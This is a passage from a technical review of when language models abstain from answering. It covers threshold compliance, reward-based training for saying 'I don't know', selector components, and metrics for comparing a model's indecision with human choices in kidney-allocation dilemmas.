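Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24 per cent on average, even in maths and science. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question, or expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

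This before-and-after comparison supports Hosseini and colleagues' suspicion that training on solvable problems discourages abstention, though it covers only two pairs of models. Results from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, also support it. The model abstained less after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

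*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on one dataset of each kind. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| False premise | 56 | 59 | 67 |
| Stale | 73 | 36 | 20 |
| Subjective | 86 | 93 | 100 |
| Underspecified context | 62 | 68 | 62 |
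| Underspecified intent | 100 | 84 | 96 |

All three models still answered about a third of the maths problems that lacked necessary information. The samples seem to have been small, because the percentages are consistent with 14 to 56 unanswerable questions of each kind. The low abstention rates on stale questions may also be misleading. AbstentionBench labels a question stale if its answer changed after the models it first tested were trained, so a newer model may have learned the new answer. Of the three models, Gemini 3 abstained least on this dataset and was also the most accurate.

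The subjective category counts a definite answer to a controversial question as an error, but people disagree about whether a model should withhold such answers.

### Testing whether models follow a threshold

Ordinary factual questions have right answers, so whether a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* breaks down what following a stated threshold requires:

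1. The model must treat abstaining as an available reply.
2. It must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
3. It must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

The study examines 12 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from four openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main comparison uses 500 short questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

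At *t* = 0.75, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line included, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The table gives abstention rates in per cent for the finished version of each model, for the average of all 12 checkpoints, and for two other open models.

| Model | Rule only, *t* = 0.5 | Rule only, *t* = 0.9 | With the line, *t* = 0.5 | With the line, *t* = 0.9 |
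|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

With the extra line, these models abstained just as often when the threshold was lenient as they did at *t* = 0.75, and the line raised abstention from 4 to 54 per cent even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. A developer who tried only *t* = 0.75 might wrongly conclude that the models were following a strict threshold. A high abstention rate therefore shows that the first requirement is met but is little evidence that the other two are.

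With the rate at 93 per cent, most of the 12 checkpoints had little room to abstain more often. Mistral and Phi-4 did have room, but their rates also hardly moved. Without the extra line, there was plenty of room for abstention to rise, yet the stricter threshold reduced it by an average of 5.5 points.

A model that declines a question at *t* = 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the threshold changes its estimate of being right. Without the line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 1 to 40 per cent of questions, and OLMo 3 broke it most often. With the line they seldom broke it, but only because they declined almost everything. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at *t* = 0.5, although it got 32 per cent of those right when it had to answer.

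To isolate the second requirement, the study showed each model its own answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct. A model told "70 per cent" should give the answer at *t* = 0.5 and abstain at *t* = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means a perfect switch and 0 means the threshold had no effect, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. A model that responds gradually to the stated probability can score as little as 0.22, but 0.04 is low even by that standard. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. A model can evidently apply a threshold to a probability it is given without applying it to its own uncertainty.

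The evidence on the third requirement is weaker. The study compared the answers each model withheld with those it would have withheld based on its own check of whether each answer was correct. On average, the models withheld slightly more correct answers than this self-check would have, but the result varied between checkpoints and depended on how the grader classified vague replies.

The wording of the instruction affected abstention far more than the value of the threshold *t* did. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained 24 per cent of the time when the rule was expressed as points lost for errors, and 35 and 10 per cent of the time with two paraphrases. When they were given no threshold and told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained 55 per cent of the time.

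Larger commercial models can be just as unresponsive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that the penalty for an error would be between 0.1 and 100 points. A penalty of 100 means a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. The models still answered almost everything, and an added instruction to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

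Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold retrospectively to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The scores on this exam only partly support that conclusion, because abstaining on every question would earn zero and all ten models still scored below that. Much of the gain may therefore come simply from answering fewer questions. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91 per cent and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 points.

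These flat responses conflict with Kalai and colleagues' finding that frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. The models, questions and wording all differ. Kalai and colleagues gave the threshold directly, while Wang and colleagues gave a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. Wording can't fully explain the conflict, because the 12 small checkpoints were given Kalai and colleagues' wording and still didn't abstain more at higher thresholds. Abstaining more at higher thresholds also isn't enough, since the frontier models did so and still gave too many wrong answers.

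### Rewarding "I don't know"

If prompts don't work reliably, developers can train models to abstain. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to each training question several times, a grader scores the responses, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If errors and abstentions both score 0, training rewards guessing just as tests do.

The simplest remedy is to score a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. A model with probability *p* of being right then scores 2*p* − 1 on average by answering, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 0.5, the threshold given by the earlier formula.

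Pan and colleagues object that this fixed reward treats easy and hard questions alike. Their method, TIAR, estimates *p* for each question as the share of the model's non-abstaining attempts that are correct. It then sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2*p* instead of 0.

| Chance of being right | Answering earns | Abstaining earns, fixed reward | Abstaining earns, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
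| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The threshold stays at *p* = 0.5, because abstaining beats answering only when 1 − 2*p* is greater than 2*p* − 1. The gap between the two choices doubles from 0.5 to 1 in the first and last rows. TIAR therefore pushes the model harder towards the same decision, but doesn't make it more cautious where errors are serious.

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each response an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward included 1 − 2*p*, abstaining on hard questions would earn more, which would raise the average and weaken the push towards the rare correct answers. In TIAR, Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages with the fixed rewards and then add 1 − 2*p* to those of the abstentions.

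If a model gives eight responses to one question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions, the estimated *p* is 1/3 and the average reward is −0.25. The advantages are 1.51 for a correct answer, 0.30 for an abstention and −0.90 for a wrong answer. TIAR adds 1/3 to the advantage of each abstention, raising it to 0.63, and leaves the other advantages unchanged.

The measured benefit is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR scored better than the fixed reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, using a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions. Pan and colleagues claim the best results in five of six categories, but this is true only if ties count and a win with either of their two base models is enough. Each result comes from one training run. Multiplying the correction by 0.3 gave worse results than multiplying it by 0.5 or leaving it out, which suggests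 that differences between runs may be as large as the gain.

Changing the constant reward for abstaining does move the threshold. If abstaining earns *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several values of *r* on four-option medical questions. At *r* = −0.5 the threshold is 0.25, the chance that a blind guess is right, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither of the paper's two models abstained.

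With *r* = 0, the Granite model (2 billion parameters) abstained on 78 per cent of questions and the Qwen model (4 billion) on 16 per cent. Part of this difference is justified, because when the models had to answer, Granite got only 47 per cent right and Qwen got 68 per cent. But at *r* = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so smaller differences mean little.

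Reward training can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes. Granite almost never replied "I don't know" to open-ended maths problems, so there was nothing to reward, and after training it still answered every problem. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it the reply before reward training, using medical questions of which a random 30 per cent were given the answer "I don't know". After reward training on the maths problems, this version abstained on 39 per cent of them, but only 57 per cent of the answers it did give were right. The version trained by reward alone answered every problem and got 66 per cent right, so learning to abstain had not made the remaining answers more reliable.

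### Training one model for many thresholds

A fixed reward suits only one level of caution. To let users choose the level, developers can put a confidence target *p* in each training prompt and score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*p*/(1 − *p*). Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025, but their model made about the same number of errors at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

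Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions. With a target of 0.5, an error loses 1 point, so the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. With a target of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the target's effect. The target affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

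Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Without it, an error at a target of 0.99 carries a penalty of 99 points, and such questions can outweigh the rest. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a question by (1 − *p*)*ᵇ* and raises *b* from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 0.9, the rewards for a correct answer and an error start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged.

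A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained this way on 30,000 questions, did respond to the target. As the target went from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate, averaged over eight tests, rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The effect of the target disappeared when He and colleagues restored the division, which supports their diagnosis. The effect also largely disappeared when they kept *b* at 1 throughout.

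At a target of 0.9, the model still fell short, with an average accuracy of 81 per cent. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, it got under 5 per cent right when it had to answer. It missed its targets on that test by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained only to be correct. It would have earned a higher average score by abstaining on every question.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with a model trained to state its confidence, which ordinary code then checked against the threshold. With 4 billion parameters, the stated-confidence model averaged a higher score over all questions than RLEC, 0.235 against 0.214, but with 30 billion, RLEC scored higher, 0.261 against 0.236. RLEC also allowed finer control, because the other model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

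### Checking the answers with a separate selector

Instead of training a model to abstain, developers can let it answer everything and use a second component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests this approach with Qwen3-14B:

1. The model writes an answer to every question.
2. A scorer reads the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is correct.
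3. A formula fitted on 500 questions with known answers converts the estimate into a calibrated probability.
4. The system shows the answer if this probability exceeds the threshold, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

The baseline scorer was the original model, asked whether the answer was true or false. The learned selector was a copy of that model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Much of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the baseline had shown only two of 2,000 answers.

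On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector again did better than the baseline but scored slightly less than always abstaining. The formula had been fitted on TriviaQA, and the model knew fewer of the NQ-Open answers. Some of the shortfall may come from strict grading, which counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a listed one. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. With these corrections, the NQ-Open score was too close to zero to tell whether the selector helped.

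*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found the same dependence with a simpler selector that used the models' own calibrated judgements. When its calibration data came from the test questions, the selector answered 46, 17 and 4 per cent of them at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. When calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, it answered too many questions, and at the 0.75 threshold it scored less than always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it abstained too often, which did less harm. A selector therefore needs marked answers to questions like those it will be used on. For OLMo 3, 100 marked answers were too few to beat always abstaining at the 0.75 threshold, but 200 were enough.

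### Why the training results conflict

He and colleagues report that they taught one model to follow a stated threshold, but two other studies tried this with little success. The experiments in the three studies differ in almost every respect.

| | He and colleagues | *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 4 and 30 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
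| Training questions | 30,000, maths and facts | 504, trivia | 2,276, trivia |
| Training method | rewards, *b* rising from 0 to 1 | rewards, equivalent to *b* = 1 | imitating marked decisions |
| Thresholds in training | 0 to 0.9 | 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| Test questions | maths, science, facts | short factual | short factual |
| Result | abstention rises by 30 points from 0.1 to 0.9 | coverage falls by 2 points from 0.65 to 0.85 | coverage is 17% at 0.3, 31% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.9 |

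The weak result of the Qwen3-14B experiment could be due to its rewards or its shortage of data. It used the small rewards that also failed when He and colleagues kept them fixed, and about one sixtieth as many questions. With those rewards, if every sampled response to a question is an answer rather than an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. Division by the standard deviation can't explain the result, because the experiment had already left it out. The study calls its reinforcement-learning results inconclusive.

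The choice of training thresholds seems to matter for OLMo 3. When trained on two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 0.3, a lenient threshold it had not been trained on, than at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64 per cent at 0.3 to 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75. The base model matters too, since the two-threshold method beat always abstaining at 0.75 with Qwen2.5-7B but not with OLMo 3.

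The kind of question may explain some of the remaining conflict. A model can detect an error in its working on a maths problem, but it may have no sign that it has recalled an obscure fact incorrectly. RLEC's results fit this explanation, because it met its targets far better on maths than on SimpleQA Verified.

Trained abstention can also be fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the trained OLMo 3's coverage at 0.75 from 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. In their main tests, He and colleagues vary the target but not the wording around it, so those tests don't show whether RLEC has the same weakness. A selector keeps the threshold out of the prompt and makes the comparison in ordinary code, so a stricter threshold can never cause the system to show more of the same answers.

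## Comparing a model's indecision with human choices

Tests of abstention score a model against correct answers. The kidney cases have no answer key, so researchers compare models with people instead. There are four different things that could match:

- Repeated choices: when the model chooses between the same two patients many times, do its choices split as people's choices do?
- Predicted shares: if someone asks the model what percentage of people would choose each patient, does it give the right figures?
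- Rate of indecision: across a set of questions, does the model answer "flip a coin" as often as people do?
- Placement of indecision: does the model give that answer on the same questions as people do?

A model can meet one of these targets and miss another. It might correctly predict that 70 per cent of people would choose patient A, yet choose A every time it is asked to decide. These results are consistent because predicting how people would choose is a different task from making the choice.

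Researchers can obtain a model's percentages by reading the probabilities it gives to the first token of each answer, counting its answers over repeated runs, or asking it to state the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. First-token probabilities are especially unreliable for a model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning can change them.

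### What copying costs

Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. A model that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time. A model that copies the split, choosing A on 70 per cent of runs, agrees 58 per cent of the time, since both choose A 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose B 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Copying the split also lowers agreement in this example with three answers: if 50 per cent choose A, 20 per cent choose B and 30 per cent would flip a coin, a model that always chooses A agrees 50 per cent of the time and one that copies the split agrees 38 per cent of the time.

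In the first example, two randomly chosen people also agree with each other 58 per cent of the time. A model that always sides with the majority agrees with people more often than people agree with each other, so a high agreement score is not evidence that a model answers as people do.

Whether the lost agreement matters depends on what the system is for. A program that predicts the next person's answer should always guess A. But if the system decides a thousand similar kidney cases, always choosing A means that no patient like B gets a kidney, although 30 per cent of people would have chosen B.

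### Whether people's choices are the right standard

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing AI systems with people when the systems answer the same kind of question repeatedly. They consider it a meaningful sign of misalignment if such a system gives less varied answers than people do or reports indecision less often. They also argue that always returning one option hides reasonable disagreement and makes the answer look more authoritative than it is, so people find it harder to contest.

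The second argument doesn't require the model to choose at random. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies. If a model writes "about 70 per cent of people would choose A and 30 per cent B", users can see the disagreement in a single answer, whereas if it chooses A in 70 per cent of runs, they can see it only by running the model many times. Following the recommendation therefore requires the model to predict the shares accurately, which differs from the repeated choices they measured.

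*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect differences between people. Under distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as a specified population is. Under Overton pluralism, it presents all the reasonable answers together. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) Under steerable pluralism, it adapts to a specified group or value.

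In the 70–30 case, a distributional model would choose A on 70 per cent of runs. An Overton model would give the reasons for choosing A, for choosing B and perhaps for flipping a coin. A steerable model told to put dependants first would choose the patient with dependants.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional kind for simulating a population, such as to test a survey. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a voter who wants to know how Californians are likely to vote on a ballot measure. For advice, Sorensen and colleagues favour the Overton kind, though it can create a false balance if it gives a fringe view as much space as a common one. They also say that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, which plausibly includes deciding who gets a kidney.

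#### Objections and replies

One objection to making a model copy the split in a group's choices is that a single adviser should be more consistent than a group. Boerstler and colleagues found that people were 86 per cent stable on a choice between two kidney patients that split the group 53 to 47. A model that copied this split would be only about 60 per cent stable over 20 answers, unlike almost anyone in the group. A doctor who changed her recommendation that often, with no new facts, would seem unreliable.

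Dickerson and colleagues can reply that a hospital system replaces many decision-makers, not one doctor. That is reasonable for a system that decides for a whole region, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that advises one user. Even with the regional system, people in identical situations would get different outcomes by chance, and the public might prefer a lottery with published odds to one hidden inside a model.

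Human choices also include mistakes and prejudice. If 5 per cent of people would pass over a patient because of race, a model that faithfully copies human choices will sometimes do the same. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. Somebody then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the resulting distribution no longer matches people's choices. Wu and Bodhwani recommend disclosing when a system departs from human opinion in this way, because learning what people believe is a separate task from deciding how to act on it.

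The objection about prejudice is much weaker when a model predicts what share of people would make each choice. A prediction that five per cent of people would discriminate can be true and useful even if the model making it never discriminates.

Another difficulty is that the target depends on who is sampled. The kidney data come mostly from Americans recruited online, and patients or transplant surgeons might have answered differently. Samples of specialists are often tiny. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with six cybersecurity professionals in one of its three experiments. If four of six experts choose an answer, the share of the whole profession that would choose it could plausibly be from about 30 to 90 per cent.

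A large sample can still hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent choose A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population, but it is wrong by 60 points for each group. Naming the population and reporting results by group only partly answers this objection, because it doesn't settle whose opinions ought to count.

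Data from forced choices can't show how often people are undecided. In *LIVS* (2025), a dataset of preferences about the design of public spaces, roughly half of the comparisons were neutral. *LIVS* attributes this to persistent local tensions, although some people may have seen no difference that mattered to them. If the participants had been forced to choose, a model could have matched their answers without showing any of their indecision.

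Researchers can fix this by offering people a way to decline, but the wording of that option seems to affect how often people choose it, as the earlier comparison of "flip a coin" with "I am not sure" suggested. The human rate of indecision varies with the question and the answers offered, so there is no single rate for a model to match.

Despite these objections, predicted shares remain a sound standard for a model that describes people. Human shares are a weak standard for a model that makes decisions, because copying them reproduces human errors and leads to different decisions in similar cases. The comparison is still useful as a warning. If 30 per cent of people want to flip a coin and the model never does, someone should check whether the model's decisiveness is justified.

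### Ways to measure the difference

Suppose 50 per cent of people choose A, 30 per cent would flip a coin and 20 per cent choose B. A "decisive" model never flips, while a "reversed" model flips as often as people do but swaps their shares for A and B.

| | A | Coin flip | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Decisive model | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Reversed model | 20% | 30% | 50% |

In the formulas, *pᵢ* is the share of people who give answer *i*, *qᵢ* is the model's share, and Σ means the sum over all answers.

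Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|. For the decisive model this is ½(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3, so 30 of every 100 answers would have to change to make the shares match. The reversed model also scores 0.3.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2:

½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

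An answer with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum in which its share appears. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no answer in common. The decisive model scores worse, at 0.17 against 0.10, largely because it never gives an answer that 30 per cent of people give. Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to say exactly which version they use. The decisive model's 0.17 becomes 0.12 with natural logarithms, while the square root of 0.17, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.41.

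Wasserstein distance is for answers that have an order. It measures how much probability has to move and how far. Jo uses it for survey answers that run from "a top priority" to "should not be done", and total variation for quiz-show answers, which have no order. With the coin placed between A and B, and each step counting as 1, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

1. People's running totals are 0.5 after A and 0.8 after the coin.
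2. The decisive model's are 0.7 and 0.7, so its distance is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.
3. The reversed model's are 0.2 and 0.5, so its distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The reversed model is now the worse of the two, because it moves 30 per cent of the answers all the way from A to B. This ranking assumes that a coin flip is halfway between choosing A and choosing B. That is true for someone who is nearly indifferent, but someone who flips to avoid responsibility may strongly prefer A.

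Entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 when all the answers are the same and largest when every answer is equally common. The people's entropy is 1.49 bits and the decisive model's is 0.88, a difference of −0.60 when calculated from the unrounded values. The reversed model has the same entropy and the same rate of coin flips as the people, although it favours the wrong patient. Either measure alone is therefore a poor test of whether a model matches people's choices.

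The log score penalizes the model for each person's answer. If the person gives answer *i*, the penalty is −log₂ *qᵢ*, which is larger when the model gave that answer a lower probability. The average penalty is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*. It equals the entropy of the people's answers, 1.49, when the model's probabilities match the true shares, and any other probabilities, whether more extreme or more even, give a higher average. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Agreement with a random person isn't proper, since always choosing A scores higher than giving the true shares as probabilities or sampling answers from them.

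| Measure | Decisive model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Entropy, model minus people | −0.60 | 0 |
| Average log penalty | infinite | 1.88 |

The infinite penalty may result from too few runs. If a model never flips a coin in 60 runs, its true probability of flipping might still be as high as 5 per cent, because such a model produces no flips in 60 runs about one time in 22. Moving 1 per cent of the decisive model's probability from A to flipping a coin would reduce its penalty to 2.61 bits. The log score works best with probabilities read directly from the model, or with a correction for answers that didn't appear.

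Of these measures, total variation is the easiest to explain, the log score is the best to optimise, and Wasserstein distance is appropriate only when the answers have a clear order. Reporting one of them together with the share for each answer lets readers see what kind of error the model makes.

### Calibration to human choices

Baan and colleagues introduced the general idea of calibration to human choices after showing that the usual calibration error penalises a model which predicts human shares perfectly. Other researchers had already measured distances between models and human shares. What Baan and colleagues added was a definition that applies to each question separately, along with three metrics:

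- EntCE is the model's entropy minus the people's, so it shows whether the model is too decisive or too hesitant.
- RankCS is the share of questions on which the model puts the answers in the same order of popularity as people do.
- DistCE is the total variation between the model's probabilities and the people's shares.

In the example, the reversed model has an EntCE of 0 but a DistCE of 0.3, and it gets the ranking wrong. Baan and colleagues do not specify how RankCS should score a question on which two answers get equal votes, a gap that matters for indecision.

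They tested the metrics on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adjusting its temperature cut the usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model had very large errors on fewer questions, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer questions. RankCS stayed at 0.62 because changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers.

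Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, but this holds only approximately, and only when many people answer each question. Suppose 70 per cent of people would choose A, but the dataset contains one person's answer per question. A model that gives the correct 70 and 30 per cent has an average DistCE of 0.42, while a model that is certain of A has a better score of 0.30. These scores are 1 minus the agreement rates of 58 and 70 per cent. With 100 answers per question, as in their data, the problem almost disappears.

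A newer metric handles human shares while keeping the usual practice of grouping predictions. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, starts from the standard error, which sorts predictions into bins (0.6 to 0.7, for example) and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of positive outcomes. He replaces that share with the average of the labels, which may themselves be probabilities, such as the share of people who chose A:

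SMECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |average prediction in bin *b* − average label in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of questions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. If every label is 0 or 1, the formula gives the standard error. A model that predicts every label exactly scores zero, however few questions there are. In Leznik's simulation, the standard error of such a model was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases, because he had rounded the labels to 0 or 1. Leznik acknowledges that if each label were instead one randomly drawn outcome, the standard error of a perfect model would shrink towards zero as the data grew.

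SMECE can be zero even when a model's predictions don't match people's choices, because it averages within bins. Suppose 90 per cent of people choose A on one question and 10 per cent on another, and the model predicts 50 per cent for both. The average label in the bin is also 50 per cent, so SMECE is zero, while DistCE is 0.4 on each question. SMECE also covers only two outcomes at a time, so a coin flip needs a separate calculation. DistCE is better for studying which cases leave people undecided.

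### How much two groups of people differ

Even a perfect model will not score zero on these distances, because researchers compare it with a sample of people. Suppose 30 per cent of a population would flip a coin on a particular question. In a random sample of 60 people, the share of flips has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/60), or 5.9 percentage points. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of 8.4 points. The average size of the difference is about 0.8 times that, or 7 points, and about one pair in twenty differs by more than 16 points.

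For the three answers in the example, total variation between two samples of 60 averages about 0.10. A model that matched people perfectly would get roughly this score if researchers ran it 60 times and compared it with 60 people. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the noise, because distances are never negative and can't cancel out. Larger samples reduce it slowly. Bringing the average difference on the 30–70 question below 2 points takes about 670 people in each sample.

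*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) asks the model once whether an action is acceptable for every human judgement of a moral dilemma, then takes the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers. With only two possible answers, this difference equals total variation. The equal sample sizes make it easy to build a fair baseline by replacing the model with a second group of people of the same size.

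Baan and colleagues built such a baseline from their existing data. They drew 20 of the 100 human answers to each question, treated the shares among those 20 as a model's predictions, and measured the DistCE against all 100. They did this twice and compared the two spreads of errors using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The spreads for the two human samples differed by 0.004, while RoBERTa's differed from one of them by 0.688, or by 0.611 after the temperature adjustment. The baseline slightly understates human error because the 20 answers were among the 100. A fresh group of 20 people would have had errors about a fifth larger, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap to RoBERTa.

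#### A baseline from new participants

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Kamath, Madathil and colleagues recruited new people for their baseline. They randomly chose 105 questions from COPA, an older test of commonsense reasoning, and split each into two items. Each of the 210 items pairs a situation with a possible effect, such as a drought and the loss of crops. People rated the likelihood of the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, and after attention checks each item had ratings from 25 to 30 people. Eight models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated every item 30 times.

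Thirty new participants then rated 30 of the items. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, and those of a third group, who saw slightly different wording, had a correlation of 0.97. Kamath and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the groups' distributions. This is limited evidence that the distributions match, because with about 30 people per group, the test can detect only a gap of roughly 36 percentage points or more between the groups' cumulative percentages at some point on the scale.

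The baseline from new participants shows which of the models' errors are more than noise. The models' ratings were close to people's on items that people rated very likely or very unlikely, but much further away in the middle of the scale. The new participants' ratings stayed about equally close across the whole scale. Without this baseline, one could have blamed the mismatch on the items, since people also disagreed most in the middle. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's. None of the adjustments that Kamath and colleagues tried closed the gap; a later section covers them.

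Low variation across runs is a failure only if the model is supposed to reproduce a spread of opinion. A model that always answered 55 might be giving its best estimate each time, as a careful forecaster would. The errors in the middle of the scale are more serious because they also appear in the median ratings. The models seldom gave middling ratings, even where the typical person considered an effect about as likely as not.

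Models that vary less than people don't always favour extreme answers. Giarimpampa and colleagues separately measured agreement between people, between runs of one model, between models, and between models and people. Their models also varied less than people, but tended towards the middle of the scale. Both studies used ratings, but on different subjects and with different prompts, so knowing that a model varies less than people isn't enough to tell which answers it gives too often.

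### Undecided as often, but in different cases

Suppose people are undecided in 30 of 100 cases and a model is also undecided in 30, so the rates match. If the model had picked its 30 cases at random, it would still share 9 of them with people on average, because 30 per cent of 30 is 9.

| | People undecided | People decided |
|---|---|---|
| Model undecided | 9 | 21 |
| Model decided | 21 | 49 |

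The model and the people are in the same state in 58 of the 100 cases, which is the agreement expected by chance. A model that placed its indecision at random could easily share anywhere from 5 to 13 undecided cases with the people. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so it is zero when agreement is at chance level. With 20 shared cases, the two would agree in 80 cases out of 100, and kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

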